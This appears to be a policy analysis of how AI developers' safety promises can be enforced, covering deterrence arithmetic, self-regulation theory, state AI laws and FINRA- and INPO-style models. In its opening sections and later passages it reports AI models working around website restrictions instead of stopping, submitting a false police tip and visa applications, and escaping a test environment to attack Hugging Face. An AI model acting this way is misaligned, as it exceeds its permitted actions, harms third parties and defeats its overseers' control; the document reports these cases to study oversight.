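On the day OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

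In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In another, a model under test submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, which soon told developers to report such behaviour.

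Self-reporting can reveal incidents like the false tip, which a system that relied on complaints from victims would have missed. The police had received the tip, but it had been marked as spam. They had no reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it, and only Anthropic's records could show that it had.

It also shows how late a self-report can be. The two months passed without serious harm because a false tip is easy to ignore, but a model that had found a way into a hospital's computers could have done a lot of damage in that time.

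State reporting laws probably would not have sped up the disclosure. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition mostly covers death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, such as damage of more than $1 billion. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A false tip that hurt nobody would be unlikely to qualify. The 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

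The law also lets members of the public report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, even though the public's reports matter more when a developer has overlooked a harm or would prefer not to mention it.

Anthropic decided which records to search, what counted as unintended and how to describe the effects. It deserves credit for publishing such unflattering findings, but outsiders cannot tell how many incidents it missed. An auditor could estimate this with a version of the Gujarat back-checks, searching a random sample of the same records without seeing the company's results. If the auditor found 20 incidents in the sample and Anthropic had found 12 of them, the company's search probably caught about 60 percent of all incidents.

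## Sanctions and the threat of public regulation

An auditor who finds incidents that a developer missed or hid will change little unless the developer loses something as a result, such as money from a fine or lawsuit, or customers who no longer trust it. A government can also threaten to take over checks that the industry would rather carry out itself.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will keep a rule if breaking it costs more, on average, than it gains. If p is the chance that the government detects and punishes a breach, F is the fine and g is the gain, the fine deters when

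p × F > g.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lets the state seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so even if New York caught every breach, that fine would be less than 18 hours of the company's revenue.

However, revenue overstates what a company gains by breaking a rule. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires another week of testing before it releases a new model. If the model will bring in a fifth of the company's revenue, and half of that is profit, the developer gains about $960,000 by skipping the week. If detection were certain, a $1 million fine would be just enough to deter this. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $4.8 million.

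An earlier version of the law would have passed this test. It set the maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final version reduces these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat penalty of $1 million.

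A fixed maximum also deters less as a company grows. A developer with revenue of $5 billion would gain ten times as much by skipping the same week but face the same fine. The EU's AI Act avoids this by setting the maximum for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What a reputation is worth

A company with no fine to fear may still keep a promise because it wants people to believe the next one. Suppose customers' trust is worth V a year to a developer, and they would stop trusting it for good if it broke a safety promise. Let d be the value to the developer of a dollar next year compared with a dollar today. If it breaks the promise, it gains g now but loses dV next year, d²V the year after, and so on. The losses add up to dV/(1 − d), so the promise holds if

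(d / (1 − d)) × V > g.

If trust is worth $2 million a year to a developer and breaking the promise gains it $10 million, a developer with d = 0.9 keeps its word because breaking it would lose $18 million in trust. With d = 0.8, it would lose only $8 million, so it breaks the promise.

Besides impatience, the risk that a reputation will lose its value also lowers d. A developer might discount next year's dollar by 5 percent and also see a 15 percent chance each year that new technology makes its present reputation worthless. Its d is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is too low for the promise to hold. Because AI changes so fast, a developer may sincerely value its reputation but not enough to keep its promise.

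The formula assumes that customers stay away forever after a broken promise. With d = 0.9, they would have to stay away for eight years to make breaking the promise unprofitable. The formula also assumes that they always find out. If they find out only half the time, the expected loss is $9 million and breaking the promise is profitable again.

Fines and reputation can together deter a breach that neither would deter alone. For the developer with d = 0.8, reputation falls $2 million short of deterring a breach, so a $3 million fine that was certain to be imposed would be more than enough to make up the difference. A public penalty also tells customers about a breach they might have missed. But customers mainly punish conduct that hurts them, so V is probably small for a promise that protects only outsiders.

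### A government that can step in

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that polices its own members, such as stockbrokers. A broker invests a client's money, and only the broker sees whether the investment did well. A dishonest broker can report a bad result after a good one and keep the difference.

A client can guard against this by promising a success fee large enough that honesty pays better than cheating. If somebody investigates reported losses and punishes liars, a much smaller fee is enough.

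An industry body left to itself investigates too little because it serves its members, and clients have to offer those members large fees when investigations are rare. This gives brokers who would otherwise compete some of the power of a monopoly. The body doesn't cut investigations even further because very high fees would drive clients away.

Suppose a government can also investigate. It cares about the clients, but each investigation costs it more than it costs the body because it knows the industry less well. The government sees how often the body investigates before deciding how many investigations of its own to add.

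Suppose the body would investigate 5 percent of reported losses if left alone, while the government would want 40 percent. If the body investigates only 5 percent, the government investigates another 35. The members lose their large fees anyway, and some clients leave because they pay for all the investigations, most of which are now the government's more expensive ones. The body does better to investigate 40 percent itself, so that the government doesn't add any investigations.

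If an investigation costs the body 10 and the government 40, checking 100 reported losses costs clients 1,450 when the two share the work this way and 400 when the body does all of it.

In this model the threat works best when the government never has to carry it out. The industry then investigates 40 percent of cases and the government investigates none. If the legislature abolished the government's power, the industry's rate would fall back to 5 percent. A legislator might still think the power unnecessary because the government never uses it.

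### Announced rates and actual rates

The government in this model can see how much the industry body actually does, but real governments often see only what the body announces. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, van Koten (2018) asked what happens if the body can announce one rate and apply another.

If the government believed a body that announced it would investigate 40 percent of reported losses, the body could quietly investigate only 5 percent. A sensible government would expect this and ignore the announcement. Suppose it assumes the body will investigate 5 percent and plans to investigate 35 percent itself. The total would be far more than the members want, and the body could no longer get the government to investigate less by doing more itself, so it stops investigating. The government then has to investigate all 40 percent. Checking 100 reported losses now costs 1,600, four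 times as much as if the body had done the work honestly.

In van Koten's model, the problem arises entirely because the industry can depart from what it announced. Whether the government can commit to a rate in advance makes no difference. Van Koten therefore proposes a narrow remedy: the government checks that the self-regulatory body does what it announced and punishes it if it does not. This makes the body's announcements reliable, so the government's threat to step in works again. The remedy is a light form of meta-regulation, which means public oversight of a self-regulator's own rules and enforcement instead of each firm's conduct.

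### Two experiments in Prague

Economists tested both versions with paid participants at the University of Economics in Prague. In each session, 24 people played ten rounds, half as the industry body and half as the government. The instructions used neutral language. Participants kept their roles but played with a new, randomly chosen partner each round. Each player chose no investigation, a low rate of investigation (32 percent) or a high rate (67 percent). The main version used the payoffs below, with the industry body's first in each pair.

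| Government investigates | Industry body: none | Industry body: low | Industry body: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 17, 7 | 11, 13 |
| Low | 14, 4 | 10, 9 | 0, 10 |
| High | 8, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 |

The industry body would get its highest payoff, 17, by investigating at the low rate while the government does nothing. But a government that sees the body choose the low rate will add its own investigations, because they raise the government's payoff from 7 to 9, and the body then gets only 10. The body therefore does better by choosing the high rate, which deters the government from investigating and gives the body 11.

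Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, ran an experiment with 168 participants over seven sessions, in which the industry body chose first and the government saw its choice. In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the choices that theory predicts for this version of the game, compared with 11 percent expected by chance.

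People playing the government learned quickly, and more than 90 percent of their final choices were the best available reply. Those playing the industry body found it harder, perhaps because they had to predict the government's reply and gained only one point for getting it right.

The success rate supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. In two of the seven sessions, the payoffs were different and the theory predicted that both sides would investigate at the low rate. Participants who did so counted as confirming the prediction, even though the industry had not kept the government out.

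To model a government that cannot rely on the industry's word, van Koten had both sides choose at the same time, in an experiment with nine sessions and 216 participants. The predicted outcome was that the industry body would investigate nothing and the government would do all the work. Usually fewer than half the pairs chose this way in the first three rounds, but 75 to 85 percent did by the last few. In the main version, this gave them 8 and 6 points, when they could have had 11 and 13. By then, hardly any pairs still reached the outcome that was best for them jointly.

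These experiments show that people facing such payoffs learn to behave roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers derived the payoffs from the model, so the results cannot establish that real industries and governments face them. Comparing the experiments is still useful because, with the same payoff table, people ended up with a competent self-regulator or a useless one depending on whether the government could see what the industry had done.

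### When industry checks replace customers' caution

An industry's own investigations can also weaken the penalty that customers impose. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, compared two ways of keeping a broker honest. A client can leave after a bad result, which costs nothing but sometimes punishes a broker who was only unlucky. An investigation costs money but punishes only proven fraud.

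Brokers have a reason to prefer investigations, because these spare brokers who were only unlucky. They may therefore set up an industry body to investigate, and clients may then rely less on leaving their brokers. DeMarzo and colleagues found that this can benefit brokers at their clients' expense.

For example, if customers leave after any serious incident, the developer with d = 0.9 loses $18 million when one occurs. If customers instead wait for an industry investigator to prove misconduct, and the investigator succeeds in a third of the cases where there was any, the expected loss falls to $6 million. Breaking a promise to gain $10 million then becomes worthwhile. The auditors that developers promised to hire under the Joint Commitment could have the same effect if a clean report leads customers to overlook what they have seen for themselves. However, a company that had an accident despite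 taking proper care would deserve this protection.

### Which self-policing plants improved

Field evidence comes from American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses data from 1993 to 2003 to examine when plants that had committed to police themselves complied better afterwards.

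Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

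The deterrence condition treats detection and punishment as interchangeable, since doubling either one doubles the expected fine. These results suggest that detection improved compliance more than punishment did. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky attributes them to regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists", but notes that large penalties also improve compliance. Short also thinks activists can help by adding surveillance.

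The finding about threats may partly reflect which plants made commitments. Plants that volunteered without being threatened were probably already willing to improve, while those that volunteered under threat may mainly have wanted the threat to go away. The finding is also consistent with the DeMarzo model, because the government in that model threatens to investigate more, which is closer to surveillance than to a larger fine.

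*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Toffel and Short, found a similar division. Plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less, but both effects appeared only among plants with clean records. Regulators seem to have reduced inspections at the right plants. But if plants follow through because they are closely watched, fewer inspections could eventually undo the improvement.

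The results suggest that stern language alone is not a reliable way to influence AI developers. In October the White House's task force warned developers that it would not tolerate irresponsibility. It has no known inspectors, so its explicit threat lacked the surveillance that seemed to help in the Clean Air Act study.

### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has yearly revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

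The developer must also publish a report with each new model and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The comparison below draws on AGORA's copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
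| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state accepts |
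| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The maximum California fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million as the bill moved through the legislature, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law firm O'Melveny gives the same $1 million maximum for the final law.

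Both laws come close to the remedy for unreliable announcements. A safety framework is a developer's announcement of how carefully it will work, and the state can punish the developer for doing less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach in similar terms. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

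But the DeMarzo model requires a government response as well as a reliable announcement. If an industry honestly announced 5 percent, the government would do the other 35. California officials cannot make up a shortfall in this way. The analysis for the California Assembly notes that the law does not prescribe particular standards, so a developer can comply by promising little, as with the Illinois audit. Officials who find a framework too weak would have to ask the legislature for a new law.

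New York may be somewhat better placed, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could make vague duties more specific without waiting for legislators, as long as its rules stay within the law. To develop or operate its models in the state, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the office does not judge whether the developer is safe.

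Both laws also allow a developer to amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders may therefore spend up to a month judging the company by a promise it has already replaced. The justification at least gives officials a statement they can check against the facts.

A developer that honestly reports an incident may end up worse off than one that stays silent. Suppose the bad publicity from a report would cost a developer $20 million, and a developer that says nothing has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If caught, it would face the same bad publicity and a $1 million fine. Staying silent would then cost $2.1 million on average, far less than reporting.

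California and New York both make honest reporting less risky for companies by exempting incident reports from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. This may bring in more reports, but it also removes much of the reputational penalty, because customers will not know which company to avoid. The trade-off is reasonable if officials act on what they learn from the reports.

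### Enforcement since the Hugging Face attack

No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The most obvious occasion for one was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As in Illinois, the definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage.

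State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it. California designed SB 53 partly to produce evidence for future rules, but the law did not require a report on the best-known AI security incident of its first year. This shows a weakness in Ziosi's "trust but verify". Ziosi likewise concludes that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

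The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the reporting rules required. He announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over records, so it can raise the chance of detection even if no fine follows.

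Other states have made preparations too. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI not to destroy evidence (Park, 2026, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*). Any case they brought would probably have to rely on general laws, such as those on consumer protection.

### Lawsuits

A private lawsuit can cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. The RAISE Act does not create a right for victims to sue, but it preserves their rights under other laws.

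Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit advocacy group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in a San Francisco court on 29 September 2026, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Other outlets report this suit, whereas Duball described the case over the attack as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the defendants are OpenAI's operating company and the foundation linked to it. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

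The complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses another's computer system. OpenAI would probably answer that its AI models broke in without any employee telling them to. To preempt this defense, the group cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

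That law removes a defence, but the group still has to prove its case. The court may ask what OpenAI knew, and the group will have to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* identifies a similar difficulty with the federal hacking law, which requires intent, and suggests that negligence may fit the facts better. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards and tested models with hacking abilities in an environment that failed to contain them. In a negligence case, the court would decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which is also the question that matters for shirking.

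Hugging Face initially made demands of OpenAI rather than suing. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the models did and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. That sum is a hundred times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, which suggests that the fine adds little once a victim has a strong claim.

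Liability is a poor substitute for fines when a breach has harmed nobody, because nobody can sue. If a company skips a required test, a state that finds out can fine it for departing from its own framework before anything goes wrong. The strength of fines therefore matters most for breaches that have not yet caused damage.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

The threat of state regulation depends on whether states keep the power to regulate. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

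An attempt to override state laws can weaken them even if it never succeeds. The payoffs from the Prague experiments give a rough idea of how much doubt a threat can survive. An industry body that investigates at the high rate earns 11 whether or not the government is able to step in. One that investigates at the low rate earns 10 if the government can step in and 17 if it cannot. If t is the chance that the government can act, the low rate earns on average

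17 − 7t,

which is more than 11 whenever t is below about 86 percent. With these payoffs, a one-in-five chance that the government will lose its power is enough to make the industry do less. Real developers' payoffs are unknown, and with a smaller advantage from doing less, the threat could survive more doubt.

The loss of broadband money makes it more expensive for a state to enforce its own law. In the DeMarzo model, the industry polices itself just enough to keep the government from stepping in, so it does less when the government would do less. If the loss would lead a state to investigate only 20 percent of cases instead of 40, the industry would need to investigate only 20 percent itself.

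A federal law could also strengthen the threat if it replaced the state laws with inspectors and larger fines. Developers would then have one set of deadlines, which is a fair argument for it. Both states already let their officials designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rule also satisfies the state's reporting duty. But if a federal law overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers could again depart from their frameworks without a state penalty.

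The executive order has not stopped the states so far. New York passed the RAISE Act after the order, and in early December 2026, Bonta and a state senator introduced a California bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). In the DeMarzo model, an industry facing such a threat can respond only by policing itself better. A real developer can also lobby Congress to take the power to regulate AI away from the states, and may do so if lobbying costs less than the extra safety work.

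## Institutional checks on the self-regulator and on the regulator

Institutional checks give several bodies power over the same decision, so that no single agent's failure to serve its principal determines the outcome. A developer that persuades Congress to override state AI laws removes a possible check on itself.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of the serious flaws in new AI models. Adding a second reviewer who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would cut the share that both miss to 4 percent. But if the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time, both miss 12 percent. Each reviewer may also become less careful because the other is there. If each misses 45 percent of flaws, both miss about 20 percent even when their mistakes are unrelated, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

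Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators used private agencies' credit ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed. But American law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and the government hardly oversaw them (Hadfield and Clark, *Regulatory Markets*, 2026).

The people who run a check can also collude with those they oversee, or ignore their misconduct. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC later concluded that the dealers' self-regulatory body had failed to act on signs of the practice.

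Overseers can also give an agent conflicting orders. A security agency might tell a developer to let fewer people study a model's hacking abilities while a safety regulator tells it to let in more. The developer can then obey whichever order is less burdensome. Extra vetoes also block more good decisions. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10 percent of safe models, independently of each other, and a release needs approval from both, 19 percent of safe models will be held up.

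### FINRA and the SEC

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the SEC oversees FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers. When FINRA proposes a substantial change to its rules, the SEC publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

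FINRA examines its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's. To limit the influence of the firms that pay, the SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

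Brokers accept this discipline mainly because they cannot work without it. A company that dislikes the New York Stock Exchange's rules can list its shares on Nasdaq, but a broker has no other body to join. Owners cannot easily escape either. Eric Smith, the founder of a financial firm, argued that FINRA had no power over an owner who had never registered with it, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

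### INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The nuclear industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has no such legal mandate. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors, writes the binding safety rules and can shut down a plant. INPO writes more demanding standards for running a plant well. Every couple of years it sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to watch a plant's operators at work and rate it. The NRC does not approve INPO's standards and cannot amend them, though it can impose stricter rules of its own. The utilities pay for INPO through dues and cover most of the NRC's budget through fees.

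INPO cannot fine anyone. It disciplines utilities mainly by telling a gathering of the industry's chief executives how each plant has done, so the head of a badly run utility has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explained the utilities' cooperation by their fear that another serious accident anywhere could ruin all of them.

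Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the recovery plan to the company's leaders, and the chairman and president left in 1988. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

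It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in its first two decades, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which may make operators more candid but leaves the public unable to check them.

| | FINRA | INPO | Frontier Model Forum (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it writes | Binding, with SEC oversight | Stricter than the law but not legally binding | None that bind members by law |
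| Who can overrule it | SEC, then the courts | Nobody directly, but the NRC can impose its own rules | Nobody directly |
| Who pays | Brokers | Utilities | Member companies |
| Must firms join? | Yes | Not by law, but the insurer expects it | No |
| Main penalty | Permanent bar from the industry | Bad rating and higher insurance premiums | Loss of membership |

### What AI developers share with these industries

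Like the nuclear utilities, AI developers are few. Thomas estimates that a self-regulatory body for the most advanced AI would have perhaps a dozen members. FINRA has more than 3,000, which makes it easier for a dishonest firm to hide.

AI developers also have some reason to fear one another's accidents. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the White House made new demands of OpenAI and other developers. But a developer can also gain from a competitor's accident, because the competitor's customers may switch to it. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so an accident at one brought the others no new customers.

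Suppose an accident at one developer would cost a competitor $400 million through stricter regulation but bring it $300 million in new business. The competitor then has only a quarter as much reason to prevent the accident as a utility that would lose the full $400 million. The competitor also has more reason to keep its safety methods secret if they give it a commercial advantage, whereas the utilities could share operating experience without losing much.

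No American agency can shut down an AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, and no AI developer needs a registration that a self-regulatory body could revoke. Without a regulator's shutdown power behind it or a registration to revoke, an industry body for AI would have to rely on persuasion, which failed at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

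Congress could give an AI industry body powers like FINRA's, but the law would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on handing government power to private bodies. According to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court explained in 2023 that a private body may help an agency that "retains authority over the implementation of federal law" but may not create the law.

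The most important recent cases are about horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled against the law in 2022 because the FTC could not reject a rule merely for being bad policy. The FTC had told people who objected to a rule on horseshoes that it had no power to question the authority's views.

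Congress then gave the FTC the same power to change the authority's rules that the SEC has to change FINRA's. Three appeals courts have since accepted the arrangement for writing rules but disagree about enforcement, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Duncan (2026) objected that the authority can investigate an owner, search a stable and impose a fine without asking the FTC, which can only review the penalty afterwards. Duncan compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines later.

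In one case the authority's investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in a veterinarian's trailer. They fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban, although the authority accepted that the vet had bought the substance long before it was prohibited and had forgotten about it. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same enforcement powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can control enforcement by writing rules for it. The State of Oklahoma (2026) and others asked the Supreme Court in May to review that decision. The Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, so the authority could keep working there during the dispute.

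In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal telephone subsidy fund with a private administrator. The decision did not settle the matter, because that administrator advised a government agency that stayed in control. The Fifth Circuit thought the racing authority was far more independent.

FINRA's legal position is stronger because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors or withdraw its registration. The FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority. Still, in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. The court that ruled against Smith also questioned whether juries should decide cases that the SEC and FINRA now decide in-house.

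For AI, this would matter most in an emergency. Suppose an industry body wants to suspend a model that someone is using to attack a hospital's computers. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a government agency would probably need the power to approve or stop the suspension before it took effect. Congress could let the agency issue emergency orders itself, but the agency would then need experts who could judge the evidence within hours. The shortage of such experts is one of the main reasons to delegate to an industry body.

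### A supervised industry body

Thomas, a Harvard law student who previously worked in the White House budget office, proposes an AI version of FINRA. Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum would become that organisation, funded by its members' fees. It would write binding rules on matters such as minimum testing periods and outside audits, and the agency would have the final say on rules and penalties.

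Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. If the developer released the model without submitting them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer.

Critics of private regulation often warn of a race to the bottom, in which companies move to the most lenient overseer or cut safety to keep up with competitors. Thomas replies that compulsory membership prevents this because every developer must meet the same standard. The law would also exempt developers' cooperation from antitrust rules, which now discourage competitors from agreeing on safety measures.

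This would stop developers from undercutting each other, but it would not stop them from agreeing on a low standard, much as Nasdaq dealers kept their prices in step. Thomas relies on independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency that is willing to intervene. Every member company would have a board seat, so with a dozen members the board would need at least 13 independent directors for a majority like the one independent directors have at FINRA.

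### Private regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that several private regulators oversee AI companies. The government would decide what results it wants and license regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the same government targets.

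To reduce the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, the government would appoint a panel of experts to license testing firms. A firm's methods would have to give the panel high confidence that a model would not help make such a weapon, and the panel would raise its requirements as the methods improved. Hadfield and Clark think government agencies are poorly suited to inventing better tools for checking AI, and they hope the prospect of profit would draw investors and engineers into building them.

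The regulators might compete for clients by lowering their standards, because they would earn their money from the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would check the results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that cut corners. The government might have only five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a competitor that cheated. Hadfield and Clark concede that the system would fail if the government did not pay for serious oversight, and they cite the FAA's supervision of Boeing as a warning.

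Their reply works best for harms that happen often. A government can compare accident rates among self-driving cars, but it cannot wait for several biological attacks to find out which regulator is careless. Thomas points out that officials would have to run their own tests to verify the private regulators' work, which would duplicate much of it. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators, and the most advanced AI comes from only a few companies.

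Profit does not necessarily make a regulator lax. *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008) extends the DeMarzo model to compare broker-owned stock exchanges with those owned by outside shareholders. As in the original model, a broker-owned exchange tends to keep brokers honest with generous rewards. Shareholders care less about brokers' incomes, so their exchange investigates more often and relies more on punishment. It is also less likely to tolerate some cheating.

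But this result depends on customers who will trade elsewhere if they expect brokers to cheat them. Developers would be the paying customers of a private AI regulator, and the people an AI accident might hurt could not take their business away from it. Hadfield and Clark's system would therefore depend much more on the government's threat to revoke licences.

### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

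*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable for fraud that people commit by phone.

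The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI would still have faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, because its models escaped while the company was testing them. Developers would therefore still have a reason to be careful in internal testing, but certification would offer them little in return for making it safer.

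Ball proposes a collective penalty to counter the race to the bottom. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer that the body certified then loses its legal protection. A careful developer would thus have a reason to avoid a lenient body, because it could lose its own protection after another client's accident.

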